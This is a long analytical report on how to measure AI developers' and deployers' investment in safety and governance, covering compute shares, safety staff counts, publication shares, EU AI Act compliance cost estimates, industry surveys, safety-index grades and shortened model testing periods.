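Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, deliberately define capability research broadly, because they would rather include harmless work than miss real capability research. They note that classing everything an AI company does as capability work would be simple and hard to cheat, but would prevent the company from using its remaining compute for safety. They therefore exclude some categories, including narrowly defined safety work. They also ignore activities that use very little compute, to avoid arguments over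 cases that couldn't change the total.

Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. Under a rule like that, Anthropic's share would fall from 6% to 4% if a third of the compute behind it also improved its models' capabilities.

This strict approach makes sense for a limit on capability research, where companies have a motive to understate the total. As a measure of investment in safety, it would give too low a figure and could discourage useful work, because a developer that wanted a high score would avoid projects that improve both safety and usefulness. Those may be the projects it is most likely to put into its products. Developers could avoid this problem by reporting dual-purpose research as a separate category. Readers could then calculate investment in safety with and without it, and see how much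 the figure depends on the definition.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit 25% of their compute to safety. A company could reach that or any other minimum share much more easily if it counted every project with some safety benefit.

### What evaluators can see and publish

Someone with access to a company's internal data could check its safety share before a common logging system exists. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators who would also monitor its compute shares, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Amodei writes that the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators. He wants legislation to require other developers to have them, and notes that a White House accord has recommended similar steps across the industry.

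Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who had access to data on training compute and headcount. At $200 an hour, their labour would cost about $220,000, or roughly 0.05% of the estimated quarterly spending on safety compute.

Anthropic didn't pay for the study. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. That makes METR more independent than a paid auditor, but donors bear a cost that a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue could easily cover, perhaps through a fund it didn't control.

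METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public has to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, some of which was hard to describe without revealing it. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

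Publishing all the evidence would have shown readers where the uncertainty lay, though it wouldn't have ended the debate. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together.

One disclosed difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report shows why access to the private version matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of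 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

A safety share reported as "about 6%" could be similarly uncertain. An evaluator could check whether 13 to 20 July was a typical week, how much of the 6% also improved capabilities, and whether the share has risen or fallen since. These answers should be easier to publish than most of what METR saw. Anthropic has already released a rounded share for one week, so releasing rounded shares for other weeks, without chip counts, would be unlikely to help a competitor.

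## How many people work on safety at these companies, and how much do they publish?

One columnist counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in March 2026. They made up 3.4% of the four companies' staff of more than 11,000. Outsiders can attempt such a count without seeing a company's accounts, but the result depends heavily on which jobs they include.

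### The Bloomberg count

The estimate comes from a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). Olson calls the estimate rough and argues that investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error next to the money spent on making AI more powerful. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, gives the figure as 373 and notes that Olson doesn't disclose the counting method or define a safety role. The count is therefore hard to check or repeat.

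Headcount is also a poor measure of spending. Even if each of the 373 people cost $1 million a year, together they would cost less than a quarter of the $1.7 billion estimated for Anthropic's safety compute alone.

Companies vary widely around the average. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If those figures use the same definition as the total, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had about 170 between them. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a commentary sharply critical of the companies, says OpenAI had about 4,500 employees at the time and Anthropic about 1,500. Safety staff would then be 4.4% of OpenAI's employees. Anthropic's share would be 6.7% if it employed 100 of the 170, but 3.3% if it employed 50, so it is unclear from these figures which of the two had the larger share.

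The count is also nine months old. In March, OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of the year. It would then need about 356 safety staff to keep them at 4.4% of its workforce. If the number stayed at 200, their share would fall to 2.5%. Intelligibberish reports that the new jobs would be in product development, engineering, research and sales, though some of the new engineers and researchers may well work on safety.

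### What job titles miss

Many of the people who keep a policy working don't have "safety" in their job title, including many of the OpenAI employees who help write the Model Spec and the engineers who train models to follow it. Outside experts, such as the clinicians who worked on OpenAI's crisis rule, aren't on the payroll. A company may count the people who write usage policies as legal staff and those who review flagged conversations as operations staff.

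The reviewers could change the total most. The hypothetical developer with 1 billion messages a day would employ about 361 reviewers, almost as many people as Olson counted at all four companies combined.

Counting safety staff by job title can also produce too high a number. Mentat points out that alignment research, red teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. Someone in trust and safety might spend most of the day on payment fraud, and an AI security engineer might mainly protect trade secrets.

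The table shows how much these choices could matter at a developer with 5,000 employees, 170 of whom have safety titles. All the figures are assumptions.

| Who counts | Safety staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only people whose work is mainly safety | 120 | 2.4% |
| Everyone with a safety title | 170 | 3.4% |
| Safety titles, plus 10% of the time of 1,500 engineers | 320 | 6.4% |
| All of these, plus 100 policy and enforcement staff | 420 | 8.4% |
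| All of these, plus 200 contractors | 620 (of 5,200) | 11.9% |

Headcount also measures less of a company's labour than it used to, because AI agents now do some of the work. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. If safety researchers get fewer agents than their colleagues, safety's share of the research can shrink even if its share of the staff stays the same.

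### What the companies disclosed when asked

In the survey for its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies roughly how many researchers and research engineers work on teams that focus mainly on technical safety research. It asked for the number in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one. It also asked companies to count each person once, under their main team, and to distinguish immediate product safety, such as filters, from longer-term research, such as interpretability (the study of how a model works internally).

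Five of the nine companies in the index returned the survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number.

| Company | Teams or research areas named | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Safety Center | More than 10 |
| OpenAI | Eight, including preparedness, interpretability and alignment evaluations | No number |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards and others | No number |
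| Meta | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment; AI security | No number |
| Google DeepMind | No answer shown | No answer shown |

Even Z.ai's number is of limited use. The company gives only a minimum and describes the team's work as immediate product safety, so the figure doesn't show whether anyone there does longer-term research.

The other teams aren't necessarily small. A company may omit staff numbers because it doesn't want to help competitors recruit, or because it struggles to classify people who work on several things. OpenAI probably had time to answer, since it wrote several paragraphs about mental health and its emergency procedures in the same survey. A rounded figure would reveal little to competitors and still let outsiders check estimates like Olson's.

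xAI didn't return the survey. The Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, which is consistent with the two or three people that Mentat mentions.

The question covers only technical research, so even complete answers would have left out policy staff and the people who review flagged conversations. A developer could do well on this measure and have almost nobody to act on breaches of its usage policy.

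### Job advertisements

Epoch AI also keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. Its overview doesn't separate safety jobs from others, but someone could sort the archived postings by function to see whether safety's share of vacancies is rising. That would show a change sooner than an occasional survey.

Job postings show where a company wants to grow rather than how many people it has. One advertisement can lead to several hires, and a vacancy that stays open for months may reflect a shortage of candidates. Companies also fill some jobs by moving existing staff, and those moves don't appear in the archive. Sorting the postings would also depend on job titles, so it would have the same problems as Olson's count.

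### Dissolved teams and departures

Safety staff continued to leave OpenAI after the company disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024. That August, Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that nearly half the staff who had once focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The figure came from a former researcher and covered only AGI safety staff, not everyone at OpenAI who worked on safety.

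OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026. Platformer reported the closure, according to the newsletter Memorandum. OpenAI moved the team's seven members to other jobs. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist", to study how the world will change in response to AI. Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller* argues that the closure fits a pattern of forming safety teams for show and later dissolving them, but also gives OpenAI's explanation that it was a "routine reorganization".

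The closure is weak evidence of a cut in spending. Seven people are less than 0.2% of 4,500 employees, and the share of staff working on safety wouldn't change if they still did safety work in their new jobs. OpenAI may have lost a group with its own leader that could raise concerns across the company, but a headcount wouldn't show that. It is also unclear whether the team should count as technical safety staff. Intelligibberish describes its task in one article as ensuring that OpenAI's work benefits humanity, and in the other as ensuring that models follow human intent in difficult situations. A count of technical safety staff would include people who test whether models follow human intent, but might leave out people who advise on the company's mission.

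Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior figures who publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI within about a week that February. One was Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research and wrote of "constant pressures to set aside what matters most". Their reasons varied. Memorandum reports that the researcher Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI and criticised its advertising plans, which is a separate issue from a shortage of safety staff.

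These departures show that some well-informed people doubted their employers' priorities. They are weaker evidence about capacity, because a company can hire replacements, although it loses what the leavers knew and has to train their successors. People can also leave a company but stay in the field. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba moved to the OpenAI Foundation to lead its work on AI resilience, so a count of the company's employees would no longer include him.

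### Safety's share of published research

Published research is easier to examine than staffing. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) draws on 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023.

Finke gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a trend for each company to estimate how likely a new publication was to be about safety on any given date. Rounding discards information, because a title with a 51% probability counts as safety and one with 49% doesn't. A title can also be a poor guide to a paper that serves both safety and capabilities.

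Safety's share of Anthropic's posts fell clearly over the period. It rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke concluded that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally, and that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023.

The samples are too small to support a firm ranking of the companies. They average about 6 posts a year for OpenAI, 17 posts for Anthropic and 78 papers for Google DeepMind. If half of an average year's output were about safety, the 90% margin of error would be about 34 percentage points either way for OpenAI, 20 for Anthropic and 9 for Google DeepMind. Finke's trends are somewhat more precise because they also use neighbouring years, but Finke acknowledges in a cross-post of the analysis that the companies' confidence intervals overlap or almost overlap.

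Readers of the cross-post also found problems with the sources. One noted that the analysis had missed a separate alignment blog, the only place Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts. If 43 of Anthropic's 86 posts were about safety, adding 30 missed posts would raise the share from 50% to 63%. Finke agreed that a second version should include the blog's posts.

Another reader pointed out that Google DeepMind does far more scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models than the other two companies. It can publish that work freely, which lowers safety's share of its papers. Finke had thought Google DeepMind's papers reflected researchers' time better than the other companies' blog posts, partly because the standards for posting on a company's website differ from those for inclusion in an index. Both may be right, since the index could reflect the whole company's work fairly well but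 show little about the team that builds Gemini.

### What companies choose to publish

The same reader's more basic objection was that frontier developers rarely publish research that would improve their best models, while many still publish safety work. Finke had expected successful capability research to be published after about six months, but the reader thought most of it never would be.

If companies publish a larger fraction of their safety research, it will make up more of their publications than of their work. Let *s* be the share of projects that are about safety, *a* the fraction of safety projects a company publishes, and *b* the fraction of its other projects it publishes. Then:

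safety's share of publications = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

Suppose 6% of a company's projects are about safety and it publishes 60% of those.

| Fraction of other projects published | Safety's share of publications |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 61% |
| 5% | 43% |
| 10% | 28% |

The company does the same amount of safety research in every row, but its record appears to improve if it becomes more secretive about capability research and to worsen if it promotes its products more. Finke suggests that Anthropic's decline may have occurred because the teams behind products such as Claude Code became more vocal. OpenAI's rise could reflect more secrecy about capabilities, more safety research or both.

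Companies hold back some safety research too. Finke reports that safety researchers at Google DeepMind describe greater difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. This is second-hand, but if it is true, the company's publications could understate its safety work compared with its rivals'. Developers also have good reason to keep some methods secret, such as how a filter recognises a request for help with a weapon.

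### Why staff and publication shares disagree

The share of a company's staff who work on safety is usually calculated from the whole workforce, including sales and legal teams. The share of its publications that are about safety leaves those teams out. If a company has 5,000 employees, including 1,000 researchers, and 120 of the researchers work on safety, they make up 2.4% of the staff and 12% of the researchers. If the company also publishes more of its safety work than of its other research, safety could easily account for 40% or more of its publications. Anthropic's estimate that safety used 6% of its R&D compute is a share of a different total, so it can't show which of the other measures is right.

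Rankings can differ for the same reason. By Mentat's figures, OpenAI had more safety staff than any of the other three companies, but it was also much larger than Anthropic. In Finke's analysis, the two companies' recent output is roughly equal. Neither result shows whether Anthropic devotes a larger share of its effort to safety, as its reputation suggests.

Staff numbers are most useful for spotting a team that is too small for its job. On the earlier assumptions, a developer that revised its model specification every five months would spend about 5,100 hours a year on revisions. That is most of the working time of three people, and it doesn't include testing models or investigating breaches. If xAI really had a safety team of two or three, other employees would have had to do much of this work or the company would have left it undone. A difference between 3% and 5% is much harder to interpret,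 because it could come entirely from how each company labels its jobs.

Publications show which problems a company works on and give outsiders results they can check and reuse. Finke's count of them doesn't measure effort, because it gives a short post the same weight as a paper that took 20 people a year. Finke suggests using preprints, which are papers released before formal review, and weighting them by the number of authors. Counting the different people named on each company's safety papers would also give a minimum number who had worked on safety research, without any help from the company. It would miss most of the staff who write tests, run filters and review accounts, because few of them publish papers.

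## What does AI governance cost the companies that use AI, and do they fund it?

Most companies that need an AI policy are deployers. A bank that rents a model to help assess loan applications, for example, has to know where staff use it, check its results and deal with its mistakes. This work is called AI governance. Estimates made by or for the European Commission put its cost for a single sensitive system between about €6,000 and €400,000. The estimates vary mainly because they count different things.

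### What a deployer has to maintain

The table lists a deployer's main tasks and the work each involves when the supplier replaces its model.

| Task | What it involves | When the supplier changes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of AI systems, with the purpose, owner and model version of each | Update the entries |
| Internal policy | Rules on tools, data and human checks | Revise only if the model can do something new, such as act on its own |
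| Risk assessment | Who a mistake could harm, and how | Review all; redo for sensitive uses |
| Supplier checks | Contract, security, data handling, test results | Read the new terms and documents |
| Testing | Trying the system on the company's own cases | Repeat |
| Staff training | What the tool does badly and when to override it | Brief staff on changes |
| Logs | Records of what the system did | Check that they still work and show the model version |
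| Incident handling | Reporting, correcting and learning from mistakes | Check that old faults haven't returned |

When a company changes AI models, testing and risk assessment usually take the most time to repeat. Suppose a company of 200 people uses AI in 20 ways, five of which affect people's jobs, credit or health. For each new model, it spends 10 hours updating documents and its AI inventory, 4 hours testing each ordinary use, 30 hours testing and reassessing each sensitive use, and 15 minutes briefing each employee. That comes to 270 hours. If it switched models at OpenAI's launch pace, about once every seven weeks, it would spend about 2,000 hours a year, which is more than one full-time job. Switching twice a year would take 540 hours. A company can save much of this time by staying on an older model, but only while the supplier still offers it.

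A model change can also make it unclear who is responsible. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish between companies that build a system, companies that buy one and leave it unchanged, and companies that buy one and retrain it on their own data. The last group may need to have both the original training data and their own checked. The European Commission has since planned guidelines on how to divide responsibilities between suppliers and users, and on which changes are large enough to require new checks.

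### The EU's estimates for one system

The EU's AI Act sets its most demanding rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and credit decisions. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The provider may have built the system on another company's model. Deployers, the companies that use the system, have fewer duties, and human oversight is the main one with a published cost.

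Renda and colleagues estimated these costs for the Commission before it proposed the law in April 2021. They listed the activities each requirement would involve, estimated the hours needed using standard German government tables, and multiplied those hours by an hourly wage of €32. They then added the cost of purchases and extra staff. Their reference system cost €170,000 to develop.

| Requirement | Cost per system |
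|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| **Total** | **€29,277** |

The total is 17% of the development cost. It includes 343 hours of work, a fifth of an employee's time and €5,000 for security testing.

The European Commission estimated a much lower cost in its own impact assessment. It left out robustness and accuracy, because a company has to make sure its product works anyway, and treated human oversight as a cost to the deployer. That left about €10,000. It then assumed that companies already did about a third of the remaining work, which reduced the extra cost to between €6,000 and €7,000. The Commission called this 4% to 5% of the €170,000 development cost, although it is closer to 4%.

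The Commission estimated that human oversight would cost deployers €5,000 to €8,000 a year, or about a tenth of one employee's time. It expected record-keeping to cost almost nothing because systems would log their own activity. This estimate best fits a company that only uses a high-risk system, but it leaves out supplier checks, staff training and retesting.

Most experts at a workshop held for the study thought the €32 hourly wage was too low for AI specialists, and Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, repeated the objection. At €100 an hour, the study's €29,277 would rise to about €80,000. The reference system would also cost more to develop at that wage, so the percentage would rise less. The study excludes outside legal advice and the cost of a delayed launch, both of which could be large for a small company.

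The estimates also predate ChatGPT. A company can now build a hiring assistant on a rented model for far less than €170,000. If it spent €20,000 on the project, even the Commission's lower estimate would add about a third to the cost.

### Setting up a quality management system

A provider of a high-risk system also needs a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing, checking and correcting its products. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 100 employees would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and get its first product assessed, and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Most of the annual cost is the salary of one full-time employee. A company that only had to upgrade an existing system would pay €118,000 to €175,000 at the start. (The study's table has the headings for these two cases the wrong way round, but its text is clear.)

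These figures rest largely on interviews with one expert in medical software at Philips. Six of the 11 people who gave written feedback at the workshop thought the figures were the most realistic estimates. But medical device companies work under stricter rules than most businesses, so the figures may be too high for a simpler product.

The Commission left the set-up cost out of its estimate. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had quality management systems. That is reasonable for a maker of medical scanners, but a start-up selling its first recruitment tool may well have no such system, in which case the estimate omits its largest cost.

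### The dispute over €31 billion and €400,000

In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to ITIF, calculated that the AI Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. It also said a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product.

CEPS, the research institute that led the supporting study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the Center had probably applied the 17% to all investment in AI, although the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. The Center also made no allowance for work companies already did. The study's estimate for 2025, which allowed for both, was less than a tenth of the Center's.

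| Estimate for the EU in 2025 | Systems covered | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Data Innovation | All AI | €10.9 billion |
| Renda and colleagues | 10% of AI | €0.35 billion to €0.73 billion |
| European Commission | 5% to 15% of AI | €0.1 billion to €0.5 billion |

The last two rows exclude the cost of proving compliance. The Commission estimated this cost at about €100 million because it expected most providers to check their own systems. Renda and colleagues assumed an outside body would examine every high-risk system, and estimated the cost at up to €727 million.

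CEPS has the better argument on the €31 billion figure, because a law that covers a tenth of systems can't cost the same as one that covers them all. Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's report, said the debate depended on what fraction of systems would count as high-risk.

The €400,000 figure is easier to defend, although a Commission official called it false, according to Tech Monitor. CEPS suggested that the Center had simply added the maximum set-up cost to a year's maintenance, but the study also adds these costs, giving a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no existing system. The Center mistakenly applied the top of that range to firms with up to 50 employees, for which the study's maximum is €319,000. Voss later presented the maximum as a minimum, writing that setting up a system costs "at least €400,000".

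### The same cost for a small and a large firm

Renda and colleagues divided the costs into a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of employees, up to 100:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × employees / 100

For a firm with 50 employees, the study estimated a first-year cost of €216,000 to €319,000, only about a fifth less than for a firm with 100. These totals treat the full-time compliance employee's salary as a fixed cost, but the study's own table lists it as variable, which would lower the estimate for the smaller firm to between €185,000 and €287,000.

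The table below applies the study's highest estimates to two hypothetical providers. Each pays €330,000 to set up a system and assess one product, plus €71,400 a year. Each further product costs €37,500, the study's highest estimate for documents and an outside review.

| | Small provider | Large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | €10 million | €10 billion |
| High-risk products | 1 | 20 |
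| First-year cost | €401,000 | €1.1 million |
| Cost per product | €401,000 | €56,000 |
| First-year cost as a share of revenue | 4% | 0.01% |
| Maintenance as a share of revenue | 0.7% | 0.0007% |

If the small firm normally kept 10% of its revenue as profit, the first year's governance costs would take about 40% of that profit. The large firm would need more staff and audits, but even if that made governance ten times as expensive, it would pay about 0.1% of its revenue.

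A small firm that only buys and uses finished systems avoids most of this. Human oversight of three high-risk systems, at €8,000 each, would cost it €24,000 a year, or 0.24% of revenue. That gives small firms a strong reason to buy finished products rather than adapt them. Some companies told Renda and colleagues that they might not make regulated systems at all. Doing so would lower the measured cost of compliance, but customers would lose potentially useful products.

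### What the EU's delay changed

No one has yet been able to compare these estimates with what companies pay under the high-risk rules, because the rules were postponed shortly before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July. According to Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products. Companies that had prepared for the original date had already spent much of the money needed to comply.

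The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards and official guidance weren't ready, which it warned could significantly increase compliance costs. A company without a standard to follow has to pay lawyers and engineers to work out what the law requires, and may have to redo the work when the standard appears. The 2021 impact assessment had assumed that many of the standards would be available within three to four years.

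The Commission also proposed simpler technical documents for small and medium-sized companies, which it estimated would save at least €225 million a year, Eunews reported. Its 2021 estimate of the total cost of compliance was €100 million to €500 million. The two figures may cover different companies and activities, but if simpler paperwork for smaller firms saves that much, the 2021 estimate was probably too low.

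Simplifying the EU AI Act also creates work for companies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists eight changes for them to prioritise. One is a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. A company offering an image generator had to check its tools and policy against the ban even though its other duties were still a year or more away.

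### What companies say they spend

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has some of the most detailed figures on governance budgets, from a survey it ran with the consultancy McKinsey. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) says the survey covered about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in those areas. The survey excluded China.

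It asked how much organisations expected to invest in putting responsible AI into practice, which could include hiring specialists, building or buying technical systems, and paying for legal services.

| Organisation's revenue | Under $5 million | $5 million to $25 million | $25 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 59% | 32% | 9% |
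| $10 billion to $30 billion | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| $30 billion or more | 18% | 41% | 41% |

Larger companies expected to spend more on AI governance than smaller ones, but probably a smaller share of their revenue. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, $25 million is less than 0.1%, while for a company with $100 million, $1 million is 1%. Among the largest companies, 18% expected to spend less than $5 million, which is at most 0.017% of their revenue.

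Gaps in knowledge and training were a more common obstacle than money. They held back 59% of organisations, up from 51% a year earlier, while 48% named limited resources or budgets, up from 45%. Only 14% named a lack of support from executives. The first two obstacles overlap, because a company with a larger budget could pay for training or hire people who already had the knowledge.

Companies have made progress on the cheaper tasks. The share with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%, and the share with no department in charge of AI governance fell from 9% to 5%. Specialist AI governance staff had the main responsibility in 17% of organisations, up from 14%. The report's highlights wrongly describe this chart as showing 17% growth in such roles. Acting on the policies seems harder. In the survey, 44% of organisations considered unintended actions by AI systems a relevant risk, but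 only 29% were actively working to reduce it.

### What professional bodies found

The IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, surveyed people who work in those fields. Its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, as were more than 85% of those that used AI. "Working on" could cover very different amounts of effort. According to Treasury & Risk (2025), 49% of the survey's participants said their organisation didn't understand its obligations well enough.

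The IAPP surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024. One question was "Is your AI governance budget adequate?" The answers measure whether the people doing the work are satisfied with their budget, and two people with the same budget could reasonably answer differently.

Companies often give AI work to their privacy teams, so those teams' budgets are also relevant. IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024) put the median privacy budget at $375,000, unchanged for the third year in a row. A new quality management system could cost more than that in its first year. In a survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals by ISACA (2026), an association for technology professionals, 43% said their privacy budget was too small. ISACA also found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. Some companies are therefore probably giving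 AI work to teams that were already understaffed, though none of these figures measures AI governance directly.

### Whether governance is keeping up with AI use

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling up AI agents in at least one part of the business rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller organisations, it stayed at about 22%. The 2026 figures come from 595 respondents at large organisations and 1,035 at smaller ones.

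Governance improved more slowly on McKinsey's measure. The average score for responsible AI rose from 2.0 to 2.3 out of 4, where 3 means all the necessary practices are in place. About a third of organisations reached 3 in strategy, governance or the control of agents. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys had different samples and nobody knows how much the score needs to rise for a given increase in agents. But many companies seem to be expanding their use of agents before they have the controls they consider necessary. Use is at least growing fastest in the companies that can most easily afford those controls.

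### Why the survey figures are weak

All these results come from people describing their own organisations. Someone in charge of AI governance has a reason to report good progress and also to say the budget is too small, so the answers could be biased in either direction.

"Investment" is as loosely defined as developers' "safety spending", so one company may include lawyers it would have employed anyway and another may not. The AI Index doesn't say whether the amounts are annual, and it reports broad ranges rather than medians. Some percentages are also based on small groups. About 40 of the 500 organisations (8%) reported an AI incident, and 18% of those, or about seven organisations, rated their response as excellent, down from 28% a year earlier.

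Some of the publishers also sell governance services or have partners that do. The IAPP, which offers training and certificates, wrote its report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, reports that organisations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI are far more likely to see large financial benefits from AI. It concludes that this investment is a "key enabler" of value. But very large companies are the most likely to spend that much, and they also have more data, more engineers and more places to use AI, any of which could explain the benefits.

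Surveys could get more useful answers by asking about specific tasks. They could ask, for example, how many AI systems a company has in its inventory, how many hours staff spent on governance last year, and what share of sensitive uses the company has retested since its supplier last changed the model. A manager could check the answers against records, and researchers could compare companies without agreeing on what counts as investment.

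## Do policies fail because too little is spent on them?

In spring 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies how far they had put their safety frameworks into practice. OpenAI said implementation was still in progress. Anthropic and Meta said their frameworks were substantially implemented, meaning that most of the policies, processes and technical safeguards were in operation. Google DeepMind said its framework was fully implemented, and Z.ai had not published one.

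Each company measured itself against its own framework, and a framework with few commitments is easy to complete. Google DeepMind also limited its answer to what its policy requires for the risks it has detected so far, so it may have more to do if its models become more capable. Companies were asked to name any missing parts, but Anthropic and Meta named none in their published answers. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI was short of staff, had promised more than the others or was more candid.

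### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute also grades the companies, on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table shows the overall results and those for two of the six areas the institute covers.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- |
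| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

The Institute's staff collected public evidence and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the area grades.

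The grades don't measure spending. The Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and it can't assess investment in protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. A company that doubled its spending on monitoring without disclosing it would not raise its score. Companies can, however, raise their scores in the information-sharing area through cheap steps such as publishing a model's standing instructions, signing pledges and answering the survey. If Mistral improved its grade there from D- to B, its overall score would rise by at least a third of a point, enough to overtake DeepSeek and xAI.

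The Institute's recommendations are more informative about money. The Institute advises xAI to build a substantial safety team and test for more kinds of dangerous ability, which would take significant funding. It advises OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group and to set thresholds that outsiders can measure. Those changes would cost little to make, but they might later force OpenAI to delay a model.

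### Which promises companies kept

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

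The low scores might reflect a lack of spending, since good security is expensive, or a lack of disclosure. The researchers scored only what companies had disclosed, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences in public, so one with strong security could still score zero.

Twenty companies have signed a pledge, first made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish a framework for managing severe risks. In late 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies that had published one. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, to publish a full framework.

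Writing a framework costs little for a company that trains large models, so neither company can plausibly blame that cost. The tests and protections that a serious framework requires would cost much more, which may be why some companies hesitate to write one.

### Less time for testing

In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models. Testers of GPT-4 had had six months, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

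Test periods still seem to be short. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, two companies chose "more than two weeks" for the longest continuous access they gave any outside tester, rather than the options for more than three or more than five weeks. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI told the Institute that outside testers finished only after its model was already in broad use inside the company.

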